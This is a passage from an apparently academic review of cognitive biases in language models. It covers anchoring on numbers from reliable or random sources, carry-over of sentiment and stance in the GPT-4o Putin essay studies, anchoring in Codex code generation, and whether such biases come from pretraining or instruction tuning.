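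That is hard to reconcile with the rule for w, which gives the source no weight when the respondent is certain of the answer. It makes more sense for a model that predicts text, because an answer that follows a figure from a reliable reference source usually agrees with it. The models may also have answered as if the question were what the source had reported. In either case, the label "reliable" affected the answers by more than indicating the quality of the evidence.

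### A randomly chosen option and informed advice

Another experiment in the same preprint avoids the problem of prior knowledge by asking about fictional people, so the model can't have memorised the answers. Jhang wrote 32 everyday decisions between two options, such as software settings or insurance add-ons, and asked the model how likely one option was to be better for the person in the story. In some versions, one option was the status quo or a preselected default, and the prompt said that it had been assigned at random and that switching was free. In others, an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances recommended one option.

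For each kind of information, Jhang compared an option's rating when the information favoured it with its rating when the information favoured the alternative. Informed advice changed the rating by 50 to 72 percentage points, depending on the model. The randomly chosen status quo and default changed it by less than two points on average in every model, although the intervals for Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120b extended several points on each side.

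All the models therefore distinguished an informed recommendation from a random assignment, including the two whose anchoring results were too noisy to interpret. This is a fairly easy test, because the prompt states that the assignment is random. Jhang included the advice mainly to check that the method could detect any influence. The result still shows that models don't simply favour whichever option the prompt singles out.

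### When a random number still has an effect

Under the reliability explanation, a number the model believes is random should not affect its estimate. The roulette-wheel experiment showed that such numbers do affect people's estimates. The effect is also quite durable. In *Anchoring without scale distortion* (Bahník, 2021), participants compared thirteen random numbers with thirteen objects on the same scale, and each number influenced the later estimate for its own object. If GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 really ignore random numbers, they resemble a person making a sensible inference more than a person showing the classic bias.

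A small residual effect wouldn't necessarily refute the explanation, because the model may assign some probability to the "random" label being false. Psychologists and puzzle writers often call a number random and then use it for a purpose. If the model assigns a 10% probability to the number being informative, the predicted index in the earlier example is 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.08. Uncertainty about the label could explain why Gemini 3.8 Flash's index at high effort was 0.03, slightly but measurably above zero.

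Doubt is a less convincing explanation for gpt-oss-120b. Jhang also ran every test in a second format, in which the model gave five weighted estimates and the software averaged them. This made the results for gpt-oss-120b much more precise. Its index was 0.20 for random numbers (0.03 to 0.42) and 0.28 for numbers from the reliable source (0.13 to 0.43). Since the index is r × w and w should be the same for both, the ratio of the two indices is the ratio of the two probabilities. For doubt to explain both results, the model would have to consider the random generator about 70% as likely to know the answer as the reliable source. A general pull towards numbers in the prompt is a simpler explanation, although the interval for selectivity (−0.23 to 0.32) is wide enough to allow a moderate amount of inference as well. In the same format, gpt-oss-120b also moved four to five points towards the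 randomly assigned status quo and default, compared with 27 points towards informed advice.

The answer format also made a difference for other models. Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort had a selectivity of 0.17 (0.07 to 0.28) when it gave five estimates, compared with roughly zero when it gave a single number. A difference this large is hard to explain if selectivity is a fixed ability.

### Following the label

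Selectivity shows that the description of the source matters, but a model could be following a simple rule, such as "use the number if the prompt calls it reliable and ignore it if the prompt calls it random". It could do this without estimating how likely the source is to be right. GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 may follow a similar rule, which would explain why they moved towards a wrong number even when they probably knew the right one.

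Intermediate cases would help distinguish the rule from an inference. Suppose a prompt says that a source is right about 90%, 50% or 10% of the time and otherwise gives a random number. If w is 0.8, the predicted indices are 0.72, 0.40 and 0.08. A rule that responds only to words like "reliable" would not be expected to produce this sequence. An unlabelled number would also help, because its index should fall between those for the two labelled sources. Jhang's experiment had no such condition, so it couldn't test the first column of the predictions table.

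An experimenter could also leave out the label, so that the model has to infer the source's reliability from its record. The prompt might show three earlier claims by the same source on subjects where the model usually answers accurately. The claims would be correct in one version and badly wrong in the other, with no comment on them in either. To give less weight to the source's next figure in the second version, the model would have to detect the errors and infer that the source is unreliable. This is much closer to the encyclopedia example in Andreas's paper, where nothing in the text named the type of author. Success would still not show whether the model computes anything like r. That would take evidence from inside the model, of the kind that *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* begins to provide.

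### Instructions to ignore the number

Some researchers have tried to remove anchoring by telling the model to disregard the anchor. The best-known example, Lou and Sun's *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), compared answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o after hints containing a higher or a lower figure. Lou and Sun counted a model as biased on a question if the two sets of answers differed significantly and in the same direction as the hints. The answers to many questions met this standard, and the stronger models were consistently affected. According to Jhang's summary of the study, the anchoring persisted when Lou and Sun told the models to ignore the hint or to reason step by step.

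If a model is still pulled towards a number after being told to ignore it, the anchoring need not be an involuntary reflex. The model may still treat the number as evidence, because the instruction leaves open whether the number is accurate. A juror who hears a confession and then learns that it is inadmissible may still believe it, and may find it hard to set aside when reaching a verdict. Similarly, a model could still assign the number a high r after being told to ignore it, whereas being told that the number is random should lower r directly. If the instruction to ignore the number had no effect but describing it as random removed the pull completely, the two results together would favour the reliability explanation.

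Recent models can sometimes follow such instructions very well. In another of Jhang's experiments, models judged how likely an outcome was in a short everyday situation. Some prompts disclosed what had happened and asked the model to reconstruct the prediction it would have made beforehand. Adding an instruction to set the outcome aside lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's rating by an average of 48 points, to about two points below the rating it gave when it didn't know the outcome. The difference was about 50 points for gpt-oss-120b and 54 for Qwen3-8B. It was less than four points for Sonnet 5.5 and for Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort, because disclosing the outcome had little effect on their reconstructions even without the instruction.

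The prompts presented the outcome as a fact, yet GPT-6.1 Sol left it out of its answer. Instructions can therefore change how a model uses information without providing evidence that the information is unreliable. To test whether anchoring reflects an inference about the number's source, changing the description of that source is much more informative than telling the model to ignore the number.

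### Whether a justified inference is a bias

A model that moves towards a number because numbers in prompts are usually informative may not be making a mistake. This matters particularly in realistic tasks. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated price negotiations between language models and instructed the seller to use anchoring. Anchoring influenced the models much as it influences people. But a seller's opening price is usually evidence about the goods and about how low the seller will go, so a buyer has reason to take it into account. To show that a buyer was biased, an experimenter would need to know how much the opening price should have moved the offer.

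Thorstad (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, defends models along these lines. He takes his approach from the theory of bounded rationality, which judges a decision by what was reasonable for someone with limited time, information and computing power. Supporters of the theory have long argued that psychologists see too many biases in people, a tendency some of them call the "bias bias". Thorstad extends this argument to three biases reported in language models and proposes a way to rationalise each. One is apparent anchoring in models that write code.

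In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) ran the code experiment on OpenAI's Codex and Salesforce's CodeGen, using 164 programming problems. Each problem gives a function's name and inputs, a description of what it should do and a few examples. They put a second function before the problem as an anchor. It had the same name and inputs and began with the first lines of a correct solution, but then went wrong, for instance by looping over the inputs and printing each one. The original problem and the same correct opening lines came after the anchor, and the model had to continue from there.

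The anchors consistently lowered the share of correct programs. When the prompt included at least one line of the correct solution, the unnecessary loop appeared in 32–61% of Codex's programs and the print command in 26–44%. With a different anchor, which joined the inputs as text and returned the result, Codex reproduced the final line in 26–46% of its programs but the entire function in only 7–12%, so it wasn't simply copying the whole anchor. Some programs included anchor lines and still worked. Jones and Steinhardt compare this to the way people start from an initial value and adjust too little.

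The model's use of the anchor could be defended as treating it as evidence about a latent variable, the programmer's intention. Programmers write files for a purpose, and the functions in a file tend to resemble one another, so someone who finds an earlier version of the same function might reasonably conclude that its author wanted something similar, including the printing. One control experiment counts slightly against this reading. Changing the anchor function's name made almost no difference, although a shared name is one of the better signs that two functions are meant to do the same thing. The shared opening lines may have been enough on their own.

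Another experiment by Jones and Steinhardt is better evidence that models make an inference about the file, although they present it as a framing effect and as evidence that models rely on irrelevant information. They put a function for an unrelated problem, with a one-line body, before the real one. Codex's accuracy dropped from 33% to between 2% and 11%, and it often repeated the irrelevant line, especially if the line was a placeholder that programmers use in functions they haven't written yet. It repeated the placeholders `pass`, `assert False` and an error meaning "not implemented" in 92–93% of its programs, compared with 66% for `return False` and 62% for a command to print "Hello world!". CodeGen also repeated the placeholders more often, at 73–79% compared with 58–65% for the other lines.

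If the first function in a file is a placeholder, the file may well be a template, and the next function in a template is probably a placeholder too. A model that inferred what kind of file it was reading would show this difference. How common the lines are in general is a weaker explanation, because without the extra function Codex wrote `return False` more often than any of the placeholders. Even so, a rate above 60% for "Hello world!" suggests a strong tendency to copy that has nothing to do with templates.

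The prompt described the task, but the model produced something else, which doesn't help a user who wanted a working program. A continuation can be a good prediction of how a file would go on without solving the problem. Whether to call the result a bias depends on whether the model was supposed to predict the file or solve the problem. The latent-variable explanation concerns only why the output occurs, so it could be correct even if everyone agreed that the output was an error.

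### The same argument about people

Psychologists have had a similar debate about human participants. In *The "Conjunction Fallacy" Revisited* (1999), Hertwig and Gigerenzer argued that many people who fail the Linda problem have made an intelligent inference about what the experimenter means. In everyday English, "probable" can mean plausible or well supported by the evidence. Listeners normally assume that a speaker says things for a reason. The experimenter's detailed character sketch would be pointless if the question were only about the mathematics of sets, so participants choose a meaning of "probable" that makes the sketch relevant. Hertwig and Gigerenzer found that far fewer people made the error when the ambiguity was removed by asking how many women out of a group fitted each description.

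Sher and McKenzie made a comparable case about framing in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006). Two logically equivalent descriptions can convey different information because speakers don't choose between them at random. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full. Hearing "half empty" is therefore evidence that the glass used to be full, and a listener may reasonably respond to it differently than to "half full." As with the anchor from a knowledgeable source, the listener is inferring why the speaker chose those words.

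A language model learns from text by speakers who make such choices, so it could learn the same inferences. But Thorstad does not excuse every framing effect. In the disease problem, 600 people are expected to die, and participants choose between a programme with a certain outcome and a gamble. Their preference depends on whether the outcomes are described as people saved or people who will die. Talboy and Fuller (2023) found the same pattern in language models. Thorstad accepts that this effect is real and considers it undesirable.

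He presents this as an answer to the charge that bounded rationality theorists are like Voltaire's Doctor Pangloss, who insists that everything is for the best. Accepting one bias shows that the defence has limits, but it doesn't provide a rule for finding them. Someone who admired Sher and McKenzie's argument might try to defend people's responses to the disease problem too. If a critic can't tell in advance which results a defence will be used to excuse, the defence can be fitted to almost any result.

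The anchoring equation has the same weakness. It has two adjustable quantities, r and w, and an experiment with two sources provides only two indices. If a model ignores a reliable source, a defender of the equation can say that the model knew the answer, so w was low. If it follows a random number, the defender can say that it doubted the label, so r was high. The equation can therefore fit almost any result in which the reliable source has at least as much influence as the random one. The test is stricter if the researcher fixes both quantities beforehand. The researcher can estimate r by asking the model in a separate conversation how likely such a source is to be right. For w, repeated unanchored estimates give a rough value for σₘ, although their spread may understate the model's uncertainty, and the prompt can state the source's typical error. For example, if the estimates have a standard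 deviation of 0.2 on the logarithmic scale, the source's typical error is 0.1 and r is close to 1, the index should be about 0.8. An index of 0.3 would then count against the explanation that the model treats the anchor as evidence.

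## Testing whether sentiment or stance carries over from earlier text

A model could infer the attitude behind a text as well as the reliability of its source. Attitude can mean sentiment, which is how positive or negative the text is overall, or stance, which is the writer's position on a particular subject. An angry speech in defence of a politician has a negative sentiment but a favourable stance towards the politician. Sentiment and stance usually stay constant within a document, so either could be the z in the prediction formula, for example "the writer approves of this person". If a model's estimate of z also shapes its later judgements, the output can look like the halo effect or cognitive dissonance.

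### The halo effect in GPT-2

The halo effect is the tendency for a good impression of one trait of a person or product to improve judgements of their other traits. An early experiment tested for it in five OpenAI models, ranging from the first GPT (110 million parameters) to the largest GPT-2 (about 1.6 billion). These models are tiny by current standards, and the experiment is now of interest mainly for the explanation it suggested. Each model repeatedly continued a favourable prompt by 50 tokens, and software scored the sentiment of the continuations. A second version of the prompt opened with the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the halo effect, followed by "I am trying to avoid this bias."

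The continuations were strongly positive, slightly more so in the larger models, and the warning made no difference. Psychological theories of the halo effect usually involve abstract concepts and several distinct mental processes, but the experimenter pointed out that a language model needs much less than this to produce the effect. Keeping the sentiment stable helps reduce prediction errors on ordinary text, and even small models learn to represent sentiment. Two further prompts fitted this explanation. An unfavourable prompt led to negative continuations, and when negative filler text came before the favourable prompt, the continuations were neutral on average. The filler's effect suggests that the model was keeping a running estimate of the text's sentiment, since a good impression of one person should not depend much on the mood of the filler.

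The experiment measured only tone, though. In a halo effect, a good impression of one quality spreads to others, but a continuation that just keeps praising the same quality also scores as positive. An average score of zero is also ambiguous, because it could come from neutral continuations or an even mix of positive and negative ones.

Sentiment carried over from earlier text also cannot explain every halo-like pattern in later models. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* asked GPT-4o which of two faces looked more competent or more trustworthy. The model chose the face expected from human data in 88% of trials for competence and 73% for trustworthiness. For competence, the rate fell from 98% when the faces were very different to 70% when they were similar. The faces gave the model no favourable text to continue, so it must have learned some association between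 facial features and character.

### Essays about Vladimir Putin

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when they act against their beliefs. In the standard experiment, people write an essay defending a position they oppose, and researchers then measure their attitude. In the classic results, attitudes shift towards the essay's position more strongly, or only, when the writers feel that they chose to write it. Volunteers have to reconcile the essay with their beliefs because they can't explain it as obeying an order.

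In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) adapted this experiment for GPT-4o. In their first study, the model wrote one essay of about 600 words in each of 150 separate conversations. Fifty essays argued that Vladimir Putin is a good leader, 50 argued that he is a bad one, and 50 were about the normal distribution. The model then rated Putin from 1 to 7 on his leadership, his impact on Russia, his economic policies and his vision. The researchers put each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that one rating couldn't influence the next. They also told the model that the rating task was unrelated to the essay and that it should draw on its broad knowledge instead.

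The ratings still varied with the essay's stance. The researchers combined the four ratings and expressed the result in standard deviations from the overall mean. The combined rating averaged 1.04 after a favourable essay, about zero after the essay on statistics and −1.03 after an unfavourable one.

The second study, with 900 conversations, also compared choice with command. In the choice condition, Lehr and colleagues told the model that it could freely choose which kind of essay to write, but that they already had several of one kind and needed more of the other. In the command condition, they told it which essay to write, ending with a line such as "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin." Each combination of essay and instruction had 150 conversations. Before seeing the results, they predicted that choice would make no difference, because a machine presumably has no sense of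 agency.

| Essay | Mean rating, command | Mean rating, choice | Effect size, command | Effect size, choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 | 2.01 | 2.75 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 | 1.37 | 1.83 |

(The effect size is Cohen's d, the difference from the essay on statistics divided by the standard deviation within the groups.)

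Contrary to their prediction, choice increased both shifts. With the essay on statistics as the baseline, the favourable shift rose from 0.95 to 1.24 and the unfavourable one from 0.81 to 1.09, and both increases were statistically significant. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, the researchers confirmed the result with essays about Xi Jinping of China and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi of Egypt.

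Lehr and colleagues describe the effects as enormous and larger than anything in research on people. In the choice condition, the difference between favourable and unfavourable essays had an effect size of 4.18. The Gazette reports shifts of 1.5 points for Putin's leadership and two points for his impact on Russia, on a seven-point scale. Those shifts are substantial, but the effect size exaggerates them because repeated runs of one model vary so little. If people's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a 1.5-point difference would be an effect size of 1.

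The gap between favourable and unfavourable essays was 1.76 standard deviations in the command condition, where the model had no choice, and 2.32 in the choice condition, so about three-quarters of the effect appeared without choice. Lehr and colleagues acknowledge that this is atypical of people. They attribute the gap in the command condition to what they call a context window effect, in which positive text about Putin makes further positive text about him more probable. In their view, only the remaining quarter calls for a more human-like explanation.

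The human benchmark is uncertain. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis and Sleegers, 2024) repeated an essay experiment with people in many laboratories to test whether attitudes shift more under high choice than under low choice. The results did not support that prediction, and *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, 2024) discusses what one may conclude from the failure. If people don't reliably show the effect of choice, its presence in GPT-4o is weaker evidence of a humanlike process.

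### Choice as evidence of the writer's view

Lehr and colleagues argue that a context window effect can't depend on choice, so the extra shift under choice points to "some functional analog to the human sense of self". Their argument holds if only sentiment carries over. The choice prompt for a favourable essay contains more mixed language than the prompt that commands one, since it mentions unfavourable essays and the possibility of a bad leader. Sentiment alone would therefore predict a smaller shift under choice, if anything. A tendency to please the user would also predict a smaller shift, because someone who insists on praise for Putin seems more likely to admire him than someone who is collecting both kinds of essay.

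Stance is different, because the same essay reveals more about its writer's views if the writer chose to write it. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the essay = odds before × P(essay | writer approves) / P(essay | writer disapproves)

Suppose that a quarter of writers approve of Putin, so the odds that a writer approves are 1 to 3. When researchers ask for favourable essays but leave the choice open, 90% of the writers who approve and 30% of those who disapprove write one. Approving writers are three times as likely to write one, so a favourable essay makes the odds even and raises the probability that its writer approves to 50%. If researchers instead ask for unfavourable essays, and 30% of those who approve and 90% of those who disapprove write one, an unfavourable essay lowers the probability to 10%. If everyone obeys a command to write the essay, both groups are equally likely to write it,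 and the probability stays at 25% for either kind of essay.

A strict version of this inference explains the effect of choice but predicts no shift under command, where GPT-4o showed most of its shift. Sentiment could account for the shift under command, and stance for the increase under choice. Alternatively, a commanded essay could also be evidence of the writer's view if some people refuse to write against their beliefs. Suppose half of the writers who disapprove of Putin would refuse to praise him, and half of those who approve would refuse to condemn him. The probability of approval then becomes 40% after a favourable commanded essay and 14% after an unfavourable one. This makes the gap under command about 64% of the gap under choice, not far from GPT-4o's 76%. The resemblance isn't evidence for the explanation, because a slightly different refusal rate would match the figure exactly.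 It only shows that sensitivity to choice is compatible with ordinary text prediction, since people who volunteer to defend something believe in it in most of the text a model learns from.

As with anchors, telling the model to ignore the essay doesn't remove this inference, because the essay is still evidence of what its writer thinks.

Self-perception theory, one of the psychological theories that Lehr and colleagues discuss, works in a similar way. It claims that people infer their own attitudes partly from what they have done, and it doesn't require them to feel discomfort. In the calculation above, the assistant that the model is portraying takes the place of the self. Lehr and colleagues do not think that GPT-4o is conscious, and they consider mimicry of human characteristics the most likely explanation. If by a functional analogue of a self they mean an estimate of the assistant's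 attitude that influences later answers, their account may differ little from this one. But the model could form such an estimate for any writer in the text, not only the assistant.

### The commentary and the reply

In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) object that everything that influences a model's answer, including the sentence about free choice, does so through the context window, so a "context window effect" describes how the model works rather than offering a rival hypothesis. They add that small, arbitrary changes to a prompt can alter a model's answers dramatically, and that nothing in the original study shows that the effect of choice is of a different kind.

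An effect of choice can't rule out the context window as the cause. But Lehr and colleagues were considering a narrower hypothesis, that only the positive or negative content of earlier text carries over, and their second study is evidence against that as a complete explanation. Saying that the context caused the answer doesn't help predict any particular result, because it is true of all of them. A useful explanation has to identify which property of the context was responsible.

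The second objection rests on new versions of the first Putin study. Dissonance should arise only from one's own actions, so Cummins and colleagues compared essays that the model wrote with essays that the user supplied. They ran the comparison in the chat interface, then through the API, and finally with the whole exchange in a single text that labelled the essay as the model's or the user's. In all three versions, the ratings followed the essay's stance, whether the essay was attributed to the model or the user.

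The shift therefore doesn't require the model to write the essay. This is good evidence that any text in the prompt can carry over, and it would be hard to explain by dissonance. But Lehr and colleagues had already accepted that carry-over might cause some of the shift. The dispute is about the additional shift when the model is given a choice, and these experiments did not vary choice. Cummins and colleagues also overstate their case when they say that a model can't meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's. Chat software marks who wrote each message, and those marks are part of the text the model processes. An experiment can measure whether the model uses them.

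Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, restate the effect of choice as one of their two main findings. They reject the charge that they treated the model as a person, because they had written that it mimics dissonance and that their results don't indicate sentience. They also present new data that they say invalidate the evidence in the commentary. New data about authorship alone would not explain why choice matters. To explain that, an experiment has to vary choice and authorship together and compare the sizes of the shifts.

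### Essay strength and wording

Choice might also affect the model's later ratings indirectly, if looser instructions lead it to write more persuasive essays. When Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin on four scales of quality and attitude and included these scores in the analysis, the effect of choice hardly changed. Lehr told Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds*, that he had expected a context window effect and that the influence of choice made his "jaw drop". Dolan also reports small differences in quality between the essays, which did not account for the result.

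One of Claude's four questions was how good a leader the essay's writer thinks Putin is, which is close to a direct measure of stance. Adjusting for the answer made little difference, so any additional evidence about the writer's view probably came from the request, not the essay. The Bayesian explanation would predict this, because the sentence about free choice is in the request.

Adjusting for essay strength works less well when the ratings of it are unreliable. If Claude's ratings had a reliability of 0.5, adjusting for them would remove only about half of a difference that was entirely due to essay strength. Some reduction should still have been visible, so essay strength is an unlikely explanation. An experimenter could exclude it more simply by placing the same essay after both requests, labelled as the model's own work. Cummins and colleagues showed that such transcripts are easy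 to construct. Any remaining difference between choice and command would have to come from the request.

The wording of the requests is a more serious problem. Lehr and colleagues write that they held everything else constant, but the choice prompt includes a reason for the request and mentions existing essays on the other side, while the command is repetitive and insistent. Any of these differences could affect the ratings. For instance, a model might become more cautious after a forceful command and give milder ratings on any subject. That would bring both groups of ratings closer to the middle, which is the pattern in the table.

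More conversations with the same prompts can't settle this, because they all test a single pair of requests. A better experiment would use perhaps 20 versions of each request, some polite and some blunt, and vary the freedom to choose separately from the tone. It would also include irrelevant changes of the same length, such as a sentence about the planned layout of the essays. If these changes affected the ratings as much as free choice did, Cummins and colleagues would be right that there is nothing special to explain. There is a small hint in the original data that irrelevant wording can affect ratings. When the essay was on statistics, ratings of Putin were 0.11 higher with the choice wording, although a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

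### Separating sentiment from stance

Neither the original study nor the repetitions in the commentary can separate the effects of sentiment and stance, because the favourable essays praise the same man the model then rates. One way to separate them would be to have the model also rate Volodymyr Zelensky, who led Ukraine against Putin's invasion, after an essay praising Putin. Zelensky's rating should rise along with Putin's if positive sentiment carries over, but fall if the model has inferred that the writer is pro-Putin. A glowing essay on an unrelated subject, such as a favourite holiday, would test the effect of sentiment alone, since it takes no stance on Putin.

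Changing the essay's stated author can then distinguish two versions of the stance explanation. If the model estimates the views of the assistant in particular, its own rating of Putin should shift less when the prompt attributes the same essay to a named student. The experimenter could also test whether the model can infer other people's views by asking how that student would rate Putin, after saying either that she chose the topic or that her teacher assigned it. If choice raised the student's predicted rating as much as it raised the model's own, a special process concerning the self would not be needed to explain the effect.

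Clearing the context should give the same result whether sentiment or stance carries over. With ChatGPT's memory feature off, as it was in these experiments, the model has no record of the essay, so its ratings must return to normal. The test does distinguish the model from a person, whose changed attitude could outlast the session. Deleting only part of the conversation would reveal more. Removing the request but keeping the essay should eliminate any effect of choice that depended on the request. If the experimenter removed the essay instead, any remaining shift would come from the request.

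### Newer models

Lehr told Dolan that he didn't know how consistently the result would replicate or whether it was specific to GPT-4o. No one appears to have repeated the choice experiment on a model released in 2026. Other studies of language models use the term "dissonance" for different tests. *AI Through the Human Lens* (2025) gave five models contradictory prompts and looked for hedging, excessive justification or sudden changes of position. Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, challenged models, including Qwen3.5-9B, on 12 health claims and varied the authority of the source and the quality of its evidence. Such outside challenges may persuade models, have no effect or make them more extreme, but her experiment doesn't test whether models' own earlier text changes their views.

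The closest evidence on a newer model concerns a different effect of context. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* tested people, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on the same evidence about a crime, presented in different orders. All three rated the suspect as more likely to be guilty when the incriminating evidence came last, but the effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o. The essay effect may also have weakened in newer models, though that is a guess from one comparison.

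The order effect also matters when designing a replication. In the Putin studies, the ratings came soon after the essay, so the model may have given more weight to recent text. Placing a long, neutral exchange between the essay and the ratings would test this. The essay's effect should fade with distance if it comes from recent wording, but should last as long as the same writer seems to be speaking if the model has inferred the writer's stance.

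## Tracing a bias to pretraining, finetuning or the data

Changing the prompt shows what a finished model responds to, but not where in its training the response came from. If GPT-4o rates Putin more favourably after an essay it chose to write, the cause could be the many pretraining texts in which people who volunteer to argue for a view also believe it, the conversations OpenAI used for finetuning, or chance events during training. To tell these apart, researchers have to change one part of the training, keep the rest the same and measure the bias in the resulting models. Because this is expensive, the experiments so far use fairly small open models or artificial text.

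### Before and after instruction tuning

The simplest comparison is between a pretrained model and its finetuned version. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compares the two for three biases in three model families. One is the certainty effect. The control prompt offers a choice between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000, and the treatment prompt raises these chances to 80% and 100%. The $4,000 option has the higher expected value in both prompts, but people tend to switch to the $3,000 once it is certain. The bias score is the share of treatment prompts on which the model chooses the $3,000 minus the corresponding share of control prompts.

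The score rose from 0.03 to 0.29 in Mistral-7B and from 0.09 to 0.17 in Google's T5. Among OpenAI's models, it was 0.00 for the original GPT-3 and 0.67 for the finetuned text-davinci-003. Belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows, also rose in all three families. The decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one more attractive, changed less consistently. Finetuning raised T5's score from −0.15 to 0.20 when the decoy favoured the cheaper product, but lowered it from 0.02 to −0.18 when the decoy favoured the more expensive one.

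A low score before finetuning doesn't prove that the pretrained model lacks the bias, because a model that ignores the question and always prefers option B also scores zero. The researchers also had to use different methods before and after finetuning. Finetuned models wrote an answer, but pretrained models tended to reply with more questions, so the researchers compared the probabilities that the pretrained models gave to a fixed set of answers. Finetuning may have created the biases, or it may have exposed existing ones by teaching the models to answer the question.

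### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate three possible causes of bias: pretraining, the instruction data and randomness in finetuning. Their causal graph distinguishes latent bias, the patterns of behaviour a model acquires in pretraining, from observed bias, the expression of those patterns in its answers. In the graph, pretraining shapes latent bias, which in turn shapes observed bias. Instruction data could affect either, but they assume randomness affects only observed bias.

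The experiment measures only observed bias. It can show whether a model's observed biases depend more on the pretrained model or on the instruction data. It can't test whether latent bias comes from pretraining, because that is true by definition.

The experiment required two open models with different biases and public instruction data. It used OLMo-7B, which its developers had finetuned on a set of conversations called Tulu-2, and T5-11B, which was finetuned on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. The two finetuned models had opposite certainty effects, −0.13 for OLMo and 0.17 for T5. On one measure of belief bias, which compares valid arguments with believable conclusions to valid arguments about invented objects, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50.

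In the first step, Itzhak and colleagues finetuned each pretrained model on its own instruction data three times, changing only the random seed, which affects the order of the training examples and the starting values of some parameters. In the second step, called cross-tuning, they finetuned OLMo on Flan and T5 on Tulu-2, again with three seeds each. That gave 12 models, three for each combination of pretrained model and instruction data. They tested every model on 32 biases, 30 of them from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues.

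To save money, they used LoRA, a method that trains a relatively small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the cheaper finetuning improved scores by at least 85% as much as the original finetuning did.

### How much follows the pretrained model

Finetuning runs that differed only in their random seed often produced different biases. Across three seeds, OLMo finetuned on Tulu-2 had status quo bias scores of −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27, and T5 finetuned on Flan had in-group bias scores of −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67. The standard deviation between seeds, averaged over the 32 biases, was 0.08 to 0.13, depending on the model and data. That is about as large as the average absolute bias score in these models.

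Averaging over seeds recovers some of the original pattern. The averages correlate with the scores of the developers' fully finetuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, and by the criteria of Itzhak and colleagues the results agree for about two-thirds of the biases. But they count any score between −0.088 and 0.088 as neutral, so many of the agreements concern biases that neither version has. On biases where the original model scored outside that range, the majority of seeds matched its direction in only 4 of 11 cases for OLMo and 8 of 17 for T5. (LoRA and the smaller Flan dataset may be responsible for some of the mismatches.)

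To compare whole patterns of bias, they treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and tested whether the points group better by pretrained model or by instruction data. One of their measures was the silhouette score, which for a single model is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the model's average distance to the others in its group and b is its average distance to those in the other group. The average is close to 1 for two tight, separate groups and close to 0 for groups that overlap. They also calculated it from 6,000 scores for individual scenarios.

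| Grouping | Silhouette, 32 biases | Silhouette, 6,000 scenarios | Distance within groups, 32 biases | Distance between groups, 32 biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 | 1.25 | 1.27 |

Grouping by pretrained model worked better on both sets of scores. A clustering algorithm given no information about how the models were trained also nearly separated OLMo from T5 when it split the models into two groups. But the groups overlap heavily. Two models with different pretrained bases are only about 12% further apart than two with the same base.

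In the published scores for the 12 models, about 20% of the variation across the 32 biases is associated with the pretrained model, 13% with the instruction data, 11% with particular combinations of the two, and 56% with the seed. Seed differences alone would make each factor appear to have some influence. After correcting for this, the pretrained model accounts for about twice as much variation as the instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues are right that the pretrained model matters more, but their statement that models "overwhelmingly retain their pretraining biases" is too strong.

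It also hides differences between biases. The table gives averages over three seeds for four of the clearest cases.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Negativity bias | −0.20 | 0.28 | −0.19 | 0.09 |

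The framing effect and belief bias vary with the pretrained model, whereas loss aversion and negativity bias vary with the instruction data. Three seeds are too few to be sure about any single result. With OLMo and Tulu-2, for example, negativity bias ranged from −0.68 to 0.10. Still, cognitive biases probably don't all have the same origin.

Itzhak and colleagues also analysed six models that other groups had fully finetuned from Llama2-7B or Mistral-7B, on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT conversations. The silhouette score was 0.096 when they grouped the models by pretrained base and 0.014 when they grouped them by instruction data. This helps answer the objection that LoRA favours the pretrained model by leaving its parameters in place. But six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the best possible grouping would come up by chance one time in ten.

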